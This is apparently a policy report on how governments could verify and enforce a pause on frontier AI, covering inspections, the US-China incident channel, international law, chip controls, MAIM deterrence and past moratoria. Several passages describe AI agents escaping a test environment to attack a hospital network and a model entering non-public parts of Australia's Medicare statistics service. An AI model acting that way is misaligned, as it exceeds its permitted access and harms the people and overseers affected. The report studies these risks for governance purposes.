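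Some of the other measures could reach far into ordinary research. They include monitoring software on researchers' computers, undercover operations and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher acknowledges that some measures may be undesirable. Governments could reasonably accept less certainty about small experiments and concentrate on the larger ones that test whether an idea works at the frontier.

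### Protecting trade secrets and national security

The best evidence that a developer is keeping a pause, such as its code, training records and model weights, is also what a competitor would most like to have. Governments face a similar problem because the same data centre may serve both commercial customers and the military. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a violation might learn about weapons or intelligence work, but exempting all military sites would leave the other side with no assurance about those sites.

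Outsiders who hold secrets also become targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

One remedy is for inspectors to review sensitive information where it is already kept. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that American bank regulators are restricting how they send and store highly sensitive material from examinations. They will use alternatives such as reviews on the bank's premises, and will notify a bank within 72 hours if its data is compromised. METR's use of Anthropic's offices and equipment follows a similar principle.

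Another option is to have an AI model read all of a developer's code and report to human inspectors only whether it found banned research, without revealing how the developer's methods work. Scher points out that inspectors would still need to know that the model was given all the code and that nobody had tampered with the model. This may be hard to establish if the only models good enough come from the companies being inspected.

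Hardware can offer stronger protection. Some chips have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, that could run only code both parties had approved. Neither party would see the other's data. One country could use this area to test another's model and confirm that the model tested was the one in use, while the weights and test questions stayed secret. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

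Most of these less intrusive methods need years of development. Until they are ready, physical access can often substitute for them, and Scher and Thiergart think governments with enough political will could probably verify many agreements even at short notice. A pause that began in 2027 would therefore require more inspectors, and more trust in them, than one that began several years later. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to develop the technical capacity for verification, which could make the less intrusive methods available sooner.

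## What governments have agreed with one another

No government has yet agreed with another to pause or slow AI development. The duties that already bind states predate today's AI models and cover weapons, cyberattacks and outbreaks in general. Since 2023, governments have held several series of talks and made promises about AI that no court can enforce. The most specific promise came in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

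### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University (2026) credits the visit with making US-China talks on AI more pragmatic, but Stan (2026) reports that the leaders discussed guardrails and signed nothing.

Chinese and American negotiators discussed AI again during trade talks in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 24 September the presidents met at the White House. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue the AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse of the technology. Trump agreed that they should keep talking but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

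Over the next two days the governments published almost identical statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They said they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The United States called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China called it AI and promised the exchange "in November". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel is therefore based on two press statements, and either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty.

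On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue did not include a commitment to slow down.

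Exchanging testing methods could still help with a later agreement. As the testing institutes' joint exercises showed, two governments that want to rely on the same capability threshold first need to measure the capability the same way. They could compare how they run laboratory trials or cyber ranges without revealing any model's results. Biological test questions are more sensitive because some could give an attacker useful information.

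The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he accepted that AI's harmful elements needed careful management (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also reports that Trump suggested cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it names no safety mechanism.

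BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, but it does not list the guardrails, and the phrase does not appear in the Chinese account. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence of an agreed text. According to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to make AI safety rules together. He can hold both positions if he accepts rules between two governments but rejects rules from an international body.

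Bessent gave the only concrete example. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. Such a commitment also would not address criminals who use AI models to hack hospitals.

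Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, it still had no separate date. Five days after the meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. American officials may count the Shenzhen meeting as the dialogue, since Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would "advance" it. Officials may also have met privately. Public evidence shows that the presidents talked about AI in November, but not that their specialists held a working session.

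### How a warning would travel

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test environment and enter a Chinese hospital's network. The company has to notice and tell its government. US officials then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing, and if it is, someone has to send the message. Chinese officials have to judge whether the message is true, find the hospital and help it shut the agents out. The two governments have published very little about any of these steps.

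| Step | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tells its government | Nothing specific to the channel | Whether developers must report for this purpose, and how quickly |
| The government decides whether to send a warning | Bessent says the channel is for serious incidents involving a country's own models | The threshold, and whether it includes misuse by criminals, near misses or failed safety tests |
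| The government sends the warning | It should be direct and swift | Who staffs the channel, and what a warning must contain |
| The other government receives it | Nothing | Whether it must reply, investigate, warn likely victims or keep the details secret |
| The governments follow up | Nothing | Whether the sender must stop the model, share evidence or admit inspectors |

The first step could take longest, because California allows 15 days to report most critical incidents, and the report goes to the state. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the UK's simulated network in less than a day, so a warning delayed by even two days could arrive after the damage was done. A warning about stolen model weights or a suspicious DNA order might be useful for longer, because an attacker would still need time to act.

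Open-weight models are harder to fit into the scheme. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model against an American hospital, the Chinese government might not know, since the developer cannot see what people do with their own copies. American investigators would probably find out first. It is unclear whether they would have to tell the Chinese government, or whether it would have to do anything in response.

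The channel's most plausible benefit is preventing mistakes about who is responsible for an incident. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In the hospital example, a quick message from Washington might persuade Beijing that no American agency had ordered the break-in.

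But a government that had ordered it could send the same message. To be believed, Washington might have to share records of what the agents did, which could reveal the company's methods or its security weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before the first crisis. Regular reports of minor incidents would let each side check the other's honesty when little was at stake. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said that cooperation might begin with sharing non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

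Gilad Abiri writes in Caixin that incident warnings help only after something has gone wrong, and he wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before release. The same channel could carry earlier warnings if the governments chose a lower threshold. One such warning could be a failed test for dangerous biological abilities, which would start a pause under the scheme Alaga and Schuett proposed. Neither government has promised to report such a failure, and a government that received a report would have no duty to make its own developers stop.

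### The United Nations, the summits and the expert reports

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. The panel assesses research and publishes a yearly report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss the findings. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI.

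The United States opposed the panel. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The UN Security Council has far more power, because it can impose duties on every member state. It discussed AI on 23 September 2026, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors on the risks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the council could order a pause only if both governments allowed it.

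The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and have produced declarations and company promises, but no treaty.

| Meeting or body | On biological and cyber risk | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Political declaration |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU named help to non-state groups with biological or chemical weapons as a severe risk | Political declaration, plus voluntary promises by 16 companies |
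| Paris, February 2025 | The joint statement dealt mainly with inclusion, sustainability and access; the US and UK did not sign | Political declaration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | The declaration dealt mainly with access and economic benefits | Political declaration |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Developers could not rule out that some models would help novices make weapons; criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI | Expert advice, with no policy recommendations |
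| UN scientific panel and dialogue | The founding resolution covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI but does not single out either risk | Expert advice and discussion |

The Seoul meeting came closest to the idea of a pause. The 16 companies, which included the Chinese developer now called Z.AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The governments agreed to work on shared thresholds and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. If the governments had finished that work, the United States and China would now have a starting point for deciding which incidents to report.

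The expert reports make it harder for a government to justify delay by claiming that the evidence is disputed, because experts nominated by over 30 countries and organisations have reviewed it together. But neither the safety report's experts nor the UN panel can inspect a company or demand its test results. They depend on what developers publish, and much of the evidence about the newest models remains private.

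### What international law may already require

International law applies to AI even without a treaty on AI. Just Security explains that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology, and cites the International Court of Justice, which held that the laws of war apply to every kind of weapon.

The clearest duties concern biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop such weapons or help anyone else acquire them. Article IV also requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prevent the weapons' development on its territory. In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 went further, requiring every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire biological weapons. It also requires every country to control related materials and technology.

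Neither text mentions AI. A government that knowingly let a company sell practical help with biological weapons would struggle to argue that it had taken all necessary measures. The case against it would be much weaker if the company offered a model that might slightly improve a novice's chances. Each government also chooses its own measures, so one could rely on DNA screening and another on testing models, and both could say they had complied.

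The most relevant rule for cyberattacks is a country's general duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other countries' rights. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in 1949, in a case about two British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had given no warning.

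By analogy, the United States might already have a duty to warn China if it learned that an American company's AI agents were attacking Chinese hospitals. Its responsibility would depend on what officials knew and whether they took reasonable steps, so it would not be responsible for every mistake by a private company. Governments disagree about whether the rule binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, endorsed a version of it only as a voluntary norm.

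Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from the heads of AI companies require urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. Harold Koh is a former legal adviser to the US State Department. These warnings could also matter under the existing rule, because a government will find it harder to claim ignorance of a danger that its leading companies have publicly described.

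The International Health Regulations contain a more precise duty to warn. A country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be a public health emergency of international concern. The regulations include a set of questions for making that judgement, and the channel between the United States and China has no equivalent. The regulations would apply to an outbreak that someone caused with help from AI, but not to the discovery that an AI model could help cause one.

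None of these rules requires a country to test models, share the results or limit training. They could be used to hold a government responsible for ignoring a known danger, but usually only after the harm has occurred. Governments would need a new agreement to set in advance when developers must stop.

### What each side wants

The American government prefers voluntary promises at home and direct talks with China. Bessent regards American companies' lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. That lead can help defenders find and fix flaws first, but it cannot remove open-weight models from attackers' computers. The government is open to some global rules. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of AI.

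China's leaders speak more favorably of international rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Common limits would also serve China's interests, because they would constrain the leading American developers most. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. That policy gives poorer countries capable models at low cost, but if one of those models turns out to be dangerous, the policy would conflict with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

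Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Modest steps such as the incident channel are easier because neither country gives up any capability.

The European Union relies more on law. The AI Act lets it restrict models on its market, including those of American and Chinese companies. European countries also helped write the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024 and binds the states that ratify it. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit the training of AI models. The EU has no part in the channel between the United States and China, although an incident involving either country's models could easily spread to Europe.

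Countries without frontier developers have even less influence. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, a model entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Australia belongs to the international network of testing institutes, but the channel gives it no right to a warning. A country with fewer specialists might never discover such an intrusion.

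Each of these countries has a vote at the UN. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that no single state can regulate a technology that crosses borders so easily, and proposes an intergovernmental AI organisation that would include experts and civil society. Such a body could give Kenya or Australia a formal say, but it could do little about frontier training unless the United States and China joined.

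These countries would not necessarily vote for a pause, because a clinic with too few doctors might gain more from a better model than a well-staffed hospital would. In return for their support, their governments might reasonably ask for continued access to safe models and a share of the defensive tools. An easier first step would be for the United States and China to pass their warnings on to any country at risk. Neither has promised to do so, and most of the countries that would benefit have little leverage over either.

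## Enforcement and the record of earlier moratoria and treaties

If the United States and China agreed to hold back dangerous models, inspectors could report a breach, but somebody else would have to respond, and the response would have to harm the violator more than the breach had helped it. Possible penalties range from bad publicity to an attack on a data centre.

### From publicity to sanctions

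| Response | Who acts | Evidence | Speed | Danger of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Evaluators, whistleblowers, rivals, journalists | A credible account | Days | Low, though a false accusation could end cooperation |
| Contract penalty | An arbitrator the developers chose in advance | Proof that survives legal argument | Months | Low |
| Loss of government business | A government, as a customer | Officials' own judgement | Days to weeks | Low at home, higher against foreign companies |
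| Refusal of chips or cloud services | Suppliers, usually on a government's orders | Officials' judgement, sales and licence records | Days for cloud services; months or years before a lack of chips hurts | Moderate, mainly trade retaliation |
| Sanctions | Governments, alone or together | Enough to persuade allies | Weeks to years | Moderate to high |
| Disruption of an AI project | A rival state | Secret intelligence | Possibly hours | Severe |

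The longer a penalty is delayed, the larger it must be to deter a breach. In the earlier example of two developers, one that races while the other pauses gains an extra 1 a month. If an arbitrator takes a year to decide and the other developer keeps pausing, the racing developer gains 12, so the penalty must exceed 12. A penalty imposed after one month would only need to exceed 1. If half of all breaches go unpunished, both figures double. The fines in domestic AI laws are far too small to deter such breaches.

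Publicity puts pressure on an organisation quickly, but only if the organisation needs customers, staff or allies to trust it. It is less effective against a secret military laboratory, which has little reputation to lose.

Governments can also stop buying a developer's products. In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That order did not punish a broken pause, but a government could use a similar one to do so. A US order of this kind would hurt an American developer with large federal contracts much more than a Chinese developer, which probably sells little to the US government.

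Sanctions can affect a whole economy, but China and the United States could each veto any UN Security Council sanctions against them. Other governments would have to impose them on their own authority.

### Chip controls as a penalty and as a grievance

Few industries are as easy to restrict as AI chips, because a few companies dominate production. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes one essential type of manufacturing machine. But a ban on chip sales works more slowly than cutting off cloud access, because a country keeps the chips it already has, which last a few years, while a cloud company can close a customer's account the same day.

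The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent access to such chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts this. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

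The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips would meet that threshold. At the speed assumed in the earlier accounting example, they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days. A rule meant to preserve an American lead can therefore leave a Chinese company with enough computing power to do training that a joint limit would forbid.

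The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States if their owner later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement. The rule also formally repealed a 2025 control on exports of certain model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a country that obtained the weights could avoid much of the effect of a chip ban.

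China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

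A penalty affects a country's choice only if the country can avoid it by complying. Suppose losing access to American chips lowers China's payoff by 2 whether it pauses or races. Racing remains the better option by the same margin. If Washington instead relaxed its export controls while China kept to an agreed limit, and restored them after a breach, the same loss would give China a reason to comply.

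The draft treaty uses chips in this second way. Members could normally buy them if inspectors monitored their use, while non-members would normally get none. The treaty is more cautious about chipmaking machines, since a country could join, build factories and then leave with years of production ahead of it. The offer of chips would also lose value over time, because China has an emerging chip industry and each new American restriction gives it another reason to expand.

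### What the smuggling inquiry reveals about speed

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said that Nvidia follows American export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

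Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. The new rule on remote access came more than a year after that.

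Diplomacy may have caused some of the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

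The case suggests that using chips to enforce a pause could be difficult. The government had strong legal powers, a cooperative supplier and help from Singapore's police, but still took years to respond. A developer could train several generations of models in that time. Under a treaty, governments would have even more reason to avoid a dispute, because punishing a suspected breach could cause the agreement to collapse.

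### Deterrence by threatened disruption

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang described a harsher form of enforcement, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) starts with a state close to building superintelligence, which might dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI or endanger everyone if it loses control. Either way, its rivals have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, through anything from covert interference to physical attack. Each state knows this, so each should be deterred from trying to build superintelligence first. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a country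 under this regime also limits its own AI development and uses the threat of sabotage to press its rivals to do the same.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence partly by arguing that threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, because no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. The practical task is then to make the threats predictable, for example by saying clearly what would provoke a response.

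Critics doubt that states could know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 1,000 large AI projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. They would flag 18 dangerous projects and 98 harmless ones, so about five alarms in six would be false. False alarms will be common whenever dangerous projects are rare and hard to tell from ordinary ones.

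A supporter could reply that states could name conspicuous warning signs, such as an undeclared giant data centre, instead of relying on secret intelligence. A suspected country could then admit inspectors to avoid an attack. This would reduce mistakes, but it would also make deterrence much like a treaty with verification.

MIRI identifies another assumption, that there is some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time to prevent superintelligence. Better training methods could shorten the warning period or let a smaller, less visible project succeed. States could allow for this by acting earlier, but they would then have weaker evidence and more false alarms.

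Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some role for carefully designed deterrence, but they think it would slow AI development rather than halt it and could lead to military escalation. They also expect deterrence to become less stable if states protect their projects better. A rival that expects to lose the ability to interfere has a reason to act sooner.

The nuclear analogy is weakest on timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before any harm has occurred. A threat to damage computers is easier to believe because carrying it out would kill far fewer people than a nuclear war, but the country under attack would still have to decide whether the strike was the start of a larger attack.

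MAIM would also do little about biological and cyber misuse, because it targets a few very large projects. A criminal can run an open-weight model on a private computer that no foreign government knows about.

### How the draft treaty would punish a breach

The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps the threat of force but requires members to follow a procedure first. A member that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The procedure is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation.

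If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaint goes to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council can call a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, which the host must open within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

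The draft also has a quicker remedy. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off until they can. Nobody has to prove a violation first. Later chips might let the Council switch them off remotely. A shutdown does much less harm than sanctions to a country that is keeping the agreement.

A serious weakness of the procedure is that a challenge inspection needs consensus on the Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Both countries would probably insist on this veto, although the Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspection proceed unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Each would keep its own intelligence agencies watching the other, and a refusal to allow an inspection would at least give the other country some information.

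Protective actions include cyber operations, chip seizures and military strikes on AI facilities. They are a last resort after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. A country that takes one must have credible evidence, act in proportion, limit harm to civilians and state publicly what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

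Scher and colleagues argue that stating these rules openly makes deterrence more effective and abuse less likely. They cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the two countries most able to break an AI treaty have many. The draft would also permit action against countries that never joined, based on the right of self-defence. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not signed it, and many governments would not accept that an attack on a data centre is self-defence. Between major powers, the military clause is more likely to discourage a breach than to stop one already under way.

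### What happens when a member leaves

A country can also escape a limit by withdrawing. Several arms treaties let members leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered their supreme interests, and each member decides for itself whether this has happened. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but the weapons programme continued.

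| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years |
| If members cannot agree on relaxing the limit | The restrictions continue | They extend the agreement by two years or end it |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| The departing member's chips | It must remove or permanently disable them, along with its most advanced chip-making equipment | No special rule |
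| After withdrawal | Other countries may still take protective actions | Unspecified |

Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. On that assumption, four months' notice of withdrawal gives limited protection. Suppose a departing country had ten data centres like the one in the accounting example, with 10,000 chips each. It could prepare during the notice period, then use all ten together to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the draft treaty's threshold for a ban, within a month of the notice expiring.

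The draft by Scher and colleagues closes this gap in theory, because a departing country would lose the hardware it needed to race and would still face the threat of force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. But a government that no longer accepted the agreement might refuse to give up its chips, and the others would again have to choose between sanctions and an attack.

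Stronger arrangements would not depend on a country's cooperation when it withdraws. The United States and China could each hold a switch that permanently disables the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Each option would make withdrawal less attractive but would let a rival shut down or seize computers that hospitals, banks and perhaps armed forces rely on.

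Strict exit terms may also keep countries from joining. Finke thinks a state whose assessment of AI may change quickly will want a credible way out, and is more likely to break the agreement without one. His main reason for a withdrawal clause is that a country outside the agreement might catch up. If no such country existed, he would leave the clause out, and international law would then normally not allow a member to withdraw on its own. The best exit terms therefore depend on how many capable countries have joined.

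### Pauses by scientists and funders

Biologists, governments and armies have all stopped dangerous work before. The first three cases below were pauses in research, the fourth was an informal halt between rival powers, and the last two are permanent treaties.

| Case | Trigger | Participants | Checks | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Biologists feared that combining genes from different organisms could create harmful microbes | Molecular biologists in many countries | None beyond colleagues, journals and funders | July 1974 to February 1975 | A conference replaced it with safety rules |
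| Bird-flu research pause | Two teams made H5N1 viruses that could spread between ferrets | 39 leading flu researchers | None | January 2012 to January 2013 | Work resumed in countries that had set rules |
| US gain-of-function funding pause | Safety lapses at federal laboratories | Federally funded researchers studying flu, SARS and MERS | Officials controlled the grants | October 2014 to December 2017 | A review system replaced it |
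| Nuclear test moratorium | Fear of fallout and the start of talks on a test ban | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Each side's own detection equipment | November 1958 to September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and negotiations followed | 189 parties | No inspectors | Since 1975 | In force |
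| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war and the end of the Cold War | 193 parties | International inspectors | Since 1997 | In force |

The recombinant DNA moratorium began when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments. Seven months later, about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that riskier experiments should require stronger containment. The American government issued formal rules in 1976.

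Two features of this moratorium would suit AI. The letter named specific experiments instead of asking the whole field to stop, and the organisers planned a conference to decide what would replace the pause. The graded precautions also resemble today's capability thresholds. But the moratorium applied to a small group of mostly academic scientists, who lost some months of work. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI developers already have billions of dollars and their investors' expectations at stake.

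In 2012, the researchers whose results had caused the alarm joined the pause. They planned to stop for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss the work, but the pause lasted about a year. Nobody had agreed beforehand on the conditions for resuming. Both teams' papers were published during the pause, so it delayed new experiments without preventing the earlier results from spreading. A scaling pause would have the same limitation if a developer had already published a dangerous model's weights.

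Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The 2014 US pause covered such research when it might make influenza, SARS, or MERS viruses more dangerous. The government did not need inspectors because it was funding the work. It halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. An AI pause would need a similar way to exempt valuable safety research, with exemptions decided by someone who has no stake in the outcome.

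The U.S. government could not stop frontier AI developers by withholding grants, because they use mostly private money. The 2014 pause on federal funding for gain-of-function research could not bind privately funded laboratories, which officials could only ask to join. In AI, the closest substitute for control over grants is control over chips and cloud services. The 2014 pause took more than three years to produce a review system, which would be long enough in AI for developers outside a pause to overtake all those inside it.

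### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear moratorium is the closest precedent for an informal pause between hostile powers. It held for nearly three years, even though the three governments had not agreed on a treaty text or inspections. Each stopped testing on the understanding that the others would too.

The end of the nuclear testing moratorium is less encouraging. President Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. France, which had never taken part, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing and did so within days, so it had clearly prepared while the moratorium was still in force. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States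 resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test.

AI developers could prepare in the same way by stockpiling chips and improving their methods during a scaling pause. The draft treaty addresses part of this problem by letting the Council limit how many chips members make each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the treaty. Any capable developer outside an AI agreement would also likely proceed, as France did with its test.

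The treaty that followed the nuclear testing moratorium may be a more useful precedent than the moratorium itself. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without entering the others' territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement could likewise start by covering public releases and very large training runs, and leave out small experiments until governments can check them.

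### One convention without inspectors and one with them

Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, and none has ever withdrawn. But the Soviet Union, which helped negotiate the convention, secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme while it was a member. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Because the convention has no system for verifying compliance, a country that intends to cheat has little reason to withdraw.

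Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that visits would not reliably expose a weapons programme and could reveal companies' secrets and defence work. AI developers are likely to make the same objections. Small AI experiments, like biological work, need little space and have legitimate uses.

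Because the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspectorate, accusations of violations also go unresolved. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and Russia accuses American-backed laboratories in Ukraine of doing the same. Most outside experts find the Russian claims baseless. In an AI pause, a country could use an unfounded accusation as an excuse to resume training.

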